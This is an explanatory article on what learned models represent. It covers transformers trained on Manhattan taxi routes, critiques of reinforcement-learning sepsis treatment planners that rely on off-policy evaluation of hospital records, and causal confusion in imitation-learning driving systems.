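A network that gives taxi directions is easier to check for a learned model than one that plays Sokoban or chess, because its whole environment is a street map. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on routes through Manhattan. The networks gave almost perfect directions for ordinary trips. But the routes they generated implied a map with impossible streets, and some of the networks often failed after a single forced detour. In September 2026, another group looked inside the most robust of these networks and found an accurate map and a reason why the network sometimes made mistakes.

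### Three kinds of route

The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. Each training example lists the numbers of the origin and destination intersections, then the moves between them and an end marker, such as "north, north, east, end". The network learns to predict the next item in the list and never receives coordinates or a map. Like the Sokoban agent, it has no separate search algorithm. It produces a route one move at a time.

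Vafa and colleagues made three training sets:

- *Shortest paths* has 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between the start and end of a real taxi trip.
- *Noisy shortest paths* has 31 million routes. The researchers lengthened streets by random amounts to imitate traffic, then found the shortest paths again.
- *Random walks* has 91 million routes that start at a random intersection and follow random legal moves.

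The network for shortest paths had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

All three networks gave valid routes for 96% to 99% of new trips, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-paths network were the shortest possible. Each network's top-ranked move was almost always legal. A probe also identified the taxi's current intersection from each network's activity, with 91% accuracy for shortest paths, 92% for noisy shortest paths and 99% for random walks.

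### Two tests of consistency

Making legal moves can be weak evidence of a good model. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

They therefore compared what a network allows after different routes. Imagine one block with a two-way street on each side:

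```
NW ---- NE
 |       |
 |       |
SW ---- SE
```

A taxi at SW can reach NE by going north and then east, or east and then north. The same streets lead out of NE either way, so the two routes should allow the same continuations. If a network allows "south" after one route but rules it out after the other, it makes a compression error.

Suppose one taxi goes from SW to NW and another goes from SW to SE. The first can continue east, but the second can't. A network that allows "east" after both routes, or after neither, makes a distinction error.

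On the real map, the tests use longer continuations. A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives every item in it a probability above 1%. Two routes to the same place pass the compression test only if all 30 continuations sampled after one route are allowed after the other. In the distinction test, recall is the share of real differences between two places that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct.

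| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two networks have low recall partly because of what they learned to predict. Even a network that reproduced shortest paths perfectly would rule out many legal moves because those moves lead away from the destination. But it should still treat two routes to the same corner alike, so the low compression scores are better evidence that these networks lack a consistent map.

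The compression test is also very strict. If each of the 30 continuations had 60 moves, a network would have to pass 1,800 checks for every pair of routes. Random disagreements on one move in 2,600 would make it fail half the pairs. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1% to 0.01%, the random-walk network's compression score rose from about 0.5 to 0.79, while its distinction scores barely changed. The other two networks' compression scores reached 0.36 and 0.29.

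### A map with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues had each network generate 6,400 routes between random pairs of intersections, then used an algorithm to reconstruct the map those routes implied. When a move in a route matched a real street, the algorithm drew that street. Otherwise, it added a false street to the nearby intersection that let the route continue correctly for the longest.

The map for the random-walk network had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers changed random moves in correct routes so that errors were as common as in the network's routes. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

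The control makes it unlikely that the network had a good map and only occasionally gave a wrong direction, but it doesn't rule out a good map combined with errors about position. A driver who has a perfect map but is wrong about their location will choose moves that suit a different corner. The algorithm would follow those moves from the taxi's true position and add false streets to fit them.

### Forced detours

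Vafa and colleagues also overrode some of the networks' moves during a trip. A random detour replaced the network's choice with a random legal move, and an adversarial detour replaced it with the legal move the network ranked lowest. The destination was always still reachable after a detour. The table shows the share of trips with a valid route at different probabilities of a detour per move.

| Training routes | No detours | 1%, random | 10%, random | 75%, random | 75%, adversarial |
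|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% | 51% |

These figures understate the fragility of the shortest-paths network. Its routes average about 38 moves, so if each move has a 1% chance of a detour, about 68% of trips will have none. The network completed 69% of trips when the detours were random and 66% when they were adversarial, so most trips with even one detour seem to have failed.

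The random-walk network performed far better because its training data included many unusual routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where championship games, like shortest paths, leave out most of the legal choices. A network trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98 on compression and handled replaced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and usually failed when 10% of its moves were replaced.

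A detour changes the taxi's moves but not the streets, so the experiment doesn't show what a network would do if a street closed. The input format has no way to mark a street as closed, and whatever map the network has is fixed in its parameters after training.

### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged the large random-walk network's activity over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave them one vector per intersection. They then identified the taxi's position by finding the average closest to the network's current activity. This method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

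The earlier probe had shown that the taxi's position could be read from the network's activity. To test whether the network uses this information, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activity, much as other researchers had done with the Sokoban and chess networks. For example, a taxi one block west of its destination should go east. The researchers subtracted the vector for the taxi's corner and added the vector for the corner one block south of the destination. If the network uses these vectors to represent the taxi's position, it should now choose north. In 200 such cases, it chose the move that suited the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers used vectors for random intersections and 0% without an edit.

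The researchers tested for streets by inserting the vector for one intersection, giving the network a move, and checking which intersection's vector grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3%. In a second test, probes used the network's activity during ordinary trips to predict the intersection each legal move would lead to, including moves the taxi did not take. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. The network has therefore learned much of a transition model, since its activity contains the next position for a given position and move.

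The network chooses among legal moves using a part of its activity that encodes the direction from the taxi to the destination. Beckmann and colleagues call this part a goal compass. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi's course over the next 12 moves was typically within about 18° of it. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the network reached only 23% of the most distant destinations, down from 94%.

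None of the mechanisms that Beckmann and colleagues describe works out a whole route in advance. The network seems to head roughly towards its destination, one legal move at a time, so it shows less evidence of planning than the Sokoban agent does. It also takes indirect routes because it was trained on them. The researchers found that they could shorten the network's routes by editing a single direction in its activity. The edit cut the average length of successful routes from 3.7 to 1.26 times the shortest possible, but it also reduced the share of trips that ended at the destination from 94.7% to 88.6%.

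### How the network loses its place

The network tracks the taxi mainly by updating its recent positions rather than retracing every move. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the past positions from the network's activity on trips of about 30 moves, their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

The vectors for more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap, and activating one partly activates others. Normally, the signal for the true position is the strongest. If it weakens while the rest of the activity becomes noisier, the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. The network may then choose a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors, so many of these errors don't immediately lead to an illegal move, and the network can recover using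 its earlier positions.

The position signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. These situations made up 0.1% of those in routes like the training routes, where the destination was typically 9 moves from the origin. In the routes used to draw the map, where the destination was typically 32 moves away, they made up 5.4% of situations but accounted for 57% of illegal moves. Repeated adversarial detours have a similar effect because the move the network ranks lowest usually leads away from the destination.

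The compression test also creates these difficult trips. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and found that the network's activity gave the correct shared position at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they moved the destination further away in a separate set of pairs, keeping the routes the same, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The network's errors therefore seem to arise mostly during the long continuations, not from placing the ends of the two routes at different corners.

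The researchers also added the correct position vector after every move. The share of trips between random intersections that included an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. The success rate with adversarial detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. A weak position signal therefore causes some of the failures. But about three-quarters of the detour failures remained, so either this edit does not fully restore the position or the failures also have another cause.

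### Networks trained on shortest paths

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on the other two networks and found little sign of a comparable map.

| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where the position edit usually worked | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection read correctly by probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
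| Intersections whose vector gives the exact set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Success with adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

These two networks have a goal compass that influences their moves, and they carry some information about position. In a separate test on the shortest-paths network, a trained probe identified the intersection 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaged vectors. But edits using the probe's vectors produced the intended move only 20.5% of the time. There is no good evidence that these networks hold a map, though they could hold one in a form that the tests miss.

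The gap probably has more to do with the routes themselves than with network size or the amount of training. The noisy shortest-paths network was as large as the random-walk network and processed almost twice as much training data, counting repeats. A shortest path never shows what happens after a move in the wrong direction, so a network may predict it from the general direction of travel and some local patterns.

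All three networks produced routes that implied a broken map, yet the random-walk network had an accurate one. Such routes therefore can't prove that a network has failed to learn an accurate map. An accurate map also doesn't guarantee reliable navigation, because the network must also identify its place on the map and choose a useful move. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller random-walk network in which these abilities developed at different times. After 10,000 training steps, its vectors gave the exact set of legal moves for 99% of intersections, but it completed only 29% of detour trips. After 300,000 steps, its position signals were much more reliable and it completed 77% of these trips.

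Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) similarly note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that Othello-GPT's internal model of the board explains only part of the network's behaviour.

### Training networks to predict further ahead

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried to make such networks more consistent by training them to predict the next four or eight items at once. The aim was for two histories with the same future to produce similar internal activity.

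This method can also make the network represent different places too similarly. Suppose one training route goes from A through C to E, and another goes from B through D to E. Learning to predict E two steps ahead makes the network represent C and D similarly, because E follows both. In a small model with these five places, this strengthened a direct link from A to D, although no training route contained one. Zhong and colleagues therefore added two training goals. One brings each prediction of a future internal state closer to the state the network reaches when it reads the true route. The other brings the prediction closer to the network's stored vector for the correct future item.

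They tested the method on the shortest-paths data. With a 1% chance of a detour at each move, the standard network completed 69.2% of trips, the one that predicted eight items completed 71.6%, and the one that also had the extra goals completed 73.3%. Compression rose from 0.108 to 0.114 and 0.143, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.293 and 0.285. The improvements are small, chance could explain much of them, and none of these networks comes close to a consistent map.

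In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used the random-walk data instead. Their method trains a network so that a small additional model can predict the network's next internal state from its current state and the next move, much as MuZero's dynamics function does. They trained every network for six passes through the data because performance had not levelled off after one pass, the amount used in the original study.

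| Training goal | Valid routes | Compression | Success with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several items | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next item and next internal state | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

Predicting several items made these networks more robust to detours but did not improve compression. Even the standard network, though much smaller, did better than the original random-walk network, which completed 74% of trips with the same rate of detours. Longer training may explain part of the difference.

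Beckmann and colleagues compared the original network with two smaller ones, a standard network and one that also learned to predict its next internal state. All three had similarly accurate maps, but on difficult trips the original network's strongest position signal was wrong at 1.52% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the smaller standard network and 0.24% for the one that predicted its internal state. The smaller networks seem to navigate better mainly because they track their position correctly more often.

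The choice of training routes mattered much more than any of these changes to the training goal. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding more long trips with distant destinations, where the random-walk network makes most of its illegal moves. They have not tested this, and KataGo was still vulnerable to new ring attacks after similar training against known ones.

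## A sepsis treatment planner learned from hospital records

Vafa and colleagues generated the taxi routes themselves, so they knew the rule behind every move. Confounding is a much greater risk with hospital records because, like recordings of human drivers, they contain the decisions of people who could often see things that were not recorded.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced a program that learned from intensive care records how to treat sepsis. They estimated that its treatments were better on average than human doctors'. The estimate came entirely from records of past patients whom the program had not treated, and most of the later dispute is about whether such records can support it.

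### From patient records to a table

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ damage. Doctors give fluids through a vein and may add vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by constricting the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach as giving fluids until they bring no further improvement and then starting vasopressors, aiming for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. Specialists still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors, so practice varies widely.

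Komorowski and colleagues used 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital, and built the model from 80% of them. They took up to 72 hours of data per patient, covering 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and divided it into four-hour steps. The model has four parts:

- *States.* A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour summaries into 750 groups of similar patients. Two further states stand for death and discharge.
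- *Actions.* There are five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, including none, which makes 25 combinations.
- *Transitions.* For each state and action, the researchers counted which states came next. If 20 patients in one state received the same doses, and 15 of them moved to a second state and 5 to a third, the table gives probabilities of 75% and 25%.
- *Rewards.* Survival to 90 days earns 100 points and death costs 100, with a discount of 0.99 per step.

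The table has 18,750 combinations of state and action. With about 14 steps per patient, the training data contain an average of roughly ten examples of each combination, and far fewer of the rare ones. The researchers therefore excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

The AI Clinician's policy was computed by policy iteration, which starts with random doses, calculates the value of every state under them, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats until nothing changes. With so few states, this finds the exact best policy for the table, so good doses in the table aren't missed the way winning moves were in the Nim program. However, the table itself may be wrong.

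The researchers then evaluated the policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units in the United States. On the scale from −100 to 100, its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatments. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the policy recommended.

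### How the drug that helps can look harmful

An invented example shows how a table of counts can mislead readers about causes. Of 200 patients, 100 are severely ill and 100 are mildly ill. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe patients and 20 of the mild ones. The drug cuts the risk of death from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 7.5% in mild ones. The table gives the expected number of deaths.

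| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild | 1.5 of 20 (7.5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 25.5 of 100 (25.5%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The drug helps both groups, but patients who receive it die more often because most of them were already severely ill, which makes severity a confounder. A planner that put all 200 patients in a single state would withhold the drug and predict that 16% would die. In fact 25% would die, more than the 20.75% who died under the doctors' care.

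If the records include severity, the planner can compare like with like and then average over the two groups, which are equally large:

P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 7.5% = 18.75%

P(death | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

Without a measure of severity, more data can't correct the estimate. Two million patients would give the same 25.5% and 16%, only more precisely. A drug that raised the risk of death from 16% to 25.5% among equally ill patients would produce the same records.

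Adjusting for a rough measure of severity corrects only part of the error. Suppose a test correctly labels 80% of severe patients and 80% of mild patients, whether or not they receive the drug. The drug still looks harmful in both labeled groups. Among patients labeled severe, 28.7% die with the drug and 25% without it. Among those labeled mild, 18.8% die with it and 11.8% without it.

The AI Clinician's developers checked their table by simulating 2.5 million patients who received the doctors' usual doses and moved through the states as the table predicted (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). Predicted mortality was 22.47%, against a real rate of 22.5%. But the single-state table in the example would also pass this check. If half the simulated patients get the drug, it predicts a death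 rate of (25.5% + 16%) / 2 = 20.75%, which is exactly the true rate. The check shows that the table fits outcomes under the doctors' policy, but not that it can predict outcomes under a different policy, which a planner needs to do.

### What 750 states leave out

The AI Clinician's states contain far more information than a single severe-or-mild label, but anything the doctors knew that the states leave out is still a problem. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) advises readers of such studies to ask whether the program had every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions. Its example is vasopressor doses, which depend on a patient's heart condition and on what happened over the previous 24 hours. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote these guidelines.

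Clustering can also discard information in the records, because patients in the same group may differ in severity. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, tested how much the grouping matters. They trained a similar program on the same Boston database with 100 groups, then repeated the clustering four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original policy was 14%. These policies can't all be right about the best dose, though many of the differences may have little effect on survival.

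The four-hour steps create another difficulty. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) point out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a patient's blood pressure may collapse and then recover after a vasopressor within one step. The summary of that step could then show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor dose. The state should describe the patient before the doctor chose the treatment, but it would partly reflect the treatment's result. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data.

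Doctors also sometimes stop treatment because they expect the patient to die. The developers tried to remove these cases by excluding patients who died within 24 hours of the end of the data and whose vasopressors had stopped at that point. This avoids attributing expected deaths to the decision to stop treatment. But the exclusion removes only patients who died, so it could make stopping vasopressors look safer than it was.

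### Judging a policy that no doctor followed

Estimating how well a policy would do from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy. Each patient's weight is a product over all the steps of their stay:

weight = Π (probability of the given dose under the new policy / probability of that dose under the doctors' policy)

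When the new policy recommends exactly one dose at each step, a patient's weight is zero if the doctor gave a different dose even once. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time at each step, only one patient in 8,192 would receive it at all 13 steps of a stay.

Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that, on average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients counted towards the estimate for their learned policy. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, so the evaluation depends on a few unusually short stays. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice in each state matched only 167 patients.

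The AI Clinician's developers softened their policy so that it gave the recommended dose 99% of the time and other doses the remaining 1%. As a result, no patient gets a weight of exactly zero. But suppose the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other doses, and a doctor was as likely to give the recommended dose as the one the patient received. Each mismatch then still makes the patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would.

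They also used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights. This makes the estimates steadier but can bias them. Without that division, Gottesman and colleagues got values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. With one weighted method, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to beat every alternative. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted towards its score, and these were generally the healthiest.

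Jeter and colleagues noticed a similar result in the AI Clinician study, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of 500 versions of the model. Komorowski and colleagues reply that the score for giving no drugs is misleading for this reason, but that their own policy is very different because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a good answer to the claim that the program learned to do nothing, but it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice were as ill as the others.

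The developers built 500 versions of the planner and chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. Picking the best of 500 noisy estimates tends to select a version whose value was overestimated by chance, although the later test on other hospitals gives some protection. When the developers kept the policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' behaviour using 500 different clusterings, the policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of them.

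The size of the reported benefit is another reason for caution. A value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of roughly 8% or less, while 16.4% of these patients died in hospital. Halving mortality by adjusting two common treatments would be remarkable because, as Komorowski and colleagues note in the original study, attempts to find new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

### The mortality curve

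The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations has a similar weakness, though it seems more direct. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) plotted mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended doses for their own policy and got the same U-shaped curve, with mortality lowest where the gap was zero. They also got U-shaped curves for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

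Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. For the policy that never treats, the gap between the recommended dose and the dose received is the dose received, so mortality rises with the gap. The other policies give similar curves because most of their recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest doses in the data.

In the 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their curve. It uses each patient's average gap, so a patient who got one litre too much fluid and later one litre too little would count as a perfect match. They added a version that sums the absolute differences, which fixes the averaging problem but not the confounding.

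### Doubtful doses and the developers' replies

Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the program and reported a case in which it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg. They trained their version on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and they used one-hour steps. The AI Clinician's developers object that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and a different group of patients, and selected a single case. They add that the patient's own doctors had tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. The example is therefore weak evidence about the published program.

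The 2018 experiments by Gottesman and colleagues are more worrying because they show a general tendency. Their learned policies often recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the policies selected options with little or no record of failure. In another experiment, a program that could only decide whether to put patients on a ventilator ventilated them too often. It stopped doing this when it could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

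The AI Clinician's developers limited it to doses that doctors gave fairly often, to guard against untested advice. More than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose in 513 of the 750 states, but the recommendation was rarer in the other 237, nearly a third of the total.

The two groups also disagree about the reward. Jeter and colleagues argue that rewarding only survival prevents the program from learning that vasopressors correct low blood pressure. The developers answer that treatments can improve blood pressure or urine output and still worsen survival, as several trials have found. They also cite randomised trials in which early vasopressors improved shock control and less fluid seemed beneficial. These trials lend some support to the general direction of the program's advice but did not test its doses for individual patients.

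### Vasopressin timing

Norepinephrine is the standard first vasopressor for septic shock, and doctors sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin. A newer study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), covers only the decision of when to add vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start the drug. They then evaluated the learned rule on other patients, including 10,217 from 227 hospitals outside the training group.

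The program has no transition table. It estimates directly from the records how much reward tends to follow each choice, so confounding can distort those estimates.

In the outside hospitals, doctors started vasopressin in 31% of patients, whereas the rule would have recommended it for 87%. When doctors' actions matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower than when they differed. For example, if 40% of patients died when doctors' actions differed from the rule, this would correspond to about 35% dying when they matched.

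Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for measured differences between patients and calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study by intensive care clinicians, it would need to raise the odds of both treatment and death by about 46%. In the 200-patient example, severely ill patients are four times as likely to get the drug and four times as likely to die without it. The OVISS program had several measures of severity, so any hidden confounding should be weaker than in that example. But the data lacked the source of the infection and the time doctors took to control it.

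The researchers also checked whether the rule appeared to affect things it shouldn't, such as whether patients died in odd or even time blocks. The Bottom Line reports that these checks found no such effect. The odd-even test can expose some faults in the analysis, but not confounding by severity, since sicker patients are no more likely to die in an odd block than an even one.

The result also depends on the reward. The program lost 20 points for a death and gained one for each hour of survival, plus points for improvements in measures such as blood pressure. If only the points for death and survival counted, a patient who left intensive care alive after 24 hours would score the same as one who died there after 44. When the researchers gave the non-mortality parts of the reward equal weight, the method no longer found a policy with a higher estimated reward than the doctors' policy.

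Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Better timing for individual patients could still help, but OVISS can't establish this from records. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, says the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Another observational study from 2025, discussed in SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, suggests that the severity of shock matters more than fixed time limits in deciding when to start the drug.

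### Tests at other hospitals and at the bedside

Both the AI Clinician and OVISS were tested on records from many hospitals outside their training data. Such tests can reveal a rule that fits only one hospital's patients or equipment, but they are poor at detecting confounding. If doctors at a second hospital also gave the drug in the 200-patient example mainly to severe cases, it would look harmful there too. In *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) learned a separate policy, with a similar grid of doses, from 14 Pennsylvania hospitals. They evaluated it by weighted importance sampling, which is also poor at detecting confounding.

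Using a planner also changes how doctors prescribe. At a hospital that gave the drug at random, 18.75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated patients would die, the reverse of the pattern in the original records. Advice based on a confounded pattern can therefore fail as soon as doctors follow it, even at the hospital that supplied the data.

When the AI Clinician appeared, Wighton's press release for Imperial College London, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, said it could predict the best treatment strategy. But in a 2019 reply, its developers called it a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and said it needed prospective testing, which follows new patients from the start. One later experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), used 24 patient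 scenarios to study how doctors responded to its advice. Scenarios can be used to test whether the advice changes prescriptions, but not whether it helps patients live longer.

Kalimouttou and colleagues worked entirely from existing records in OVISS, so the study provides no bedside evidence. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, mistakenly calls it a prospective validation. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to use the program in real clinical settings.

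TREWS, a program that alerts staff to possible sepsis but does not choose doses, has been studied prospectively in more than 590,000 patient visits. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so this comparison could also be confounded.

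A randomised trial of a planner's advice would avoid this confounding. Neither the original AI Clinician study nor OVISS included one, so neither shows that following its planner's advice saves lives.

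## Driving systems that rely on the wrong cue

Many driving systems learn by imitation. A network receives roughly what a driver could see, and training adjusts its output to match what the driver did. Driving logs, like hospital data, record decisions without the reasons for them. A sepsis planner can go wrong because the data leave out something the doctors knew, and an imitator can also go wrong because its input includes something the driver ignored.

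### The brake light

Researchers call this problem causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network receives images of the road and the dashboard, while a second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's braking well on recorded drives, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, even though braking causes the light. If a pedestrian steps into the road while the light is off, the car doesn't brake.

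A hypothetical example shows why training favours the light. Suppose a driver stops ten times in 1,000 video frames and brakes for 20 frames each time. The light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. A network that copies the light makes two mistakes per stop, one when the braking starts and one when it ends, so it is right in 98% of frames. A network that looks for pedestrians would fit the recording better only if it were right in more than 98% of frames. But when the copying network starts driving, the light is off. The network brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only after braking, so the car never brakes.

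In the recording, the driver's earlier braking for the pedestrian is a confounder because it both turned the light on and made braking likely in the next frame. This pattern no longer holds when the network drives, because the network's actions then determine whether the light is on. De Haan and colleagues model this change as an intervention on the network's input and argue that a policy can be robust to all such changes only if it relies on the true causes of the driver's actions.

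These are causes of the driver's behaviour, which are only part of what a planner needs to know. A network could learn that drivers brake for pedestrians without being able to predict where a pedestrian will walk next.

### More input, worse driving

The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues recreated the problem in five simulated tasks: MountainCar (driving a car up a hill), Hopper (controlling a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same expert demonstrations, but one network in each pair also received the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen.

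All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not seen. When the networks performed the task themselves, those that also received the previous action as input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. But when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged almost twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

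### Finding the causes by acting

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose testing which inputs matter. If each of n input variables may or may not influence the expert, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They used 30 variables for Pong, which gives more than a billion graphs.

Training a separate policy for each graph would be impossible, so one network learns the policies for all of them. At each training step, a random mask hides some of the variables, and the network also receives the mask as input. After training, choosing a mask gives the policy that relies only on the visible variables.

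The researchers then search for the best mask in one of two ways:

- *Acting.* The system performs the task with different masks and records the total reward for each attempt. A linear model estimates how much each variable helps or hurts, and the system tries the promising masks more often.
- *Asking an expert.* The system collects situations in which the masked policies disagree most, asks the expert what to do, and looks for the mask whose actions match the answers.

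In the dashboard example, a policy would crash if it saw the light but not if it saw only the road, so a few drives would reveal which input to hide. The linear model makes the search manageable by scoring each variable separately, but it could miss variables that help only in combination.

By acting, the method found the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper and, after tens of attempts, performed nearly as well as networks without the extra input. It also removed the harm from the extra input in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. Asking an expert helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

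The demonstrations alone would not have been enough to identify which inputs caused the expert's actions. In MountainCar, each input added almost no information about the expert's action once the previous state and action were known. A standard statistical test would therefore have ruled out every input as a cause, including the car's true position and speed.

Testing by acting on a real road, however, would mean letting a car drive with a policy that might ignore pedestrians, so the method would need a realistic simulator. It also needs inputs that separate causes from irrelevant details. For the Atari games, the researchers first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself lowered performance. They did not test the method on realistic driving.

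In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid both the reward and the expert queries by having the experimenter choose the state in which a demonstration starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides a true cause. The method needs inputs that are already separated, and they tested it on only two simple control tasks.

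### Repeating the previous action

A network can infer what the driver just did even without a dashboard light, because two successive camera images show whether the car is moving. The car's speed provides much the same information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) describes a driver who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every step correctly except the one where the driver starts to move, but if it controlled the car, the car would never leave the light.

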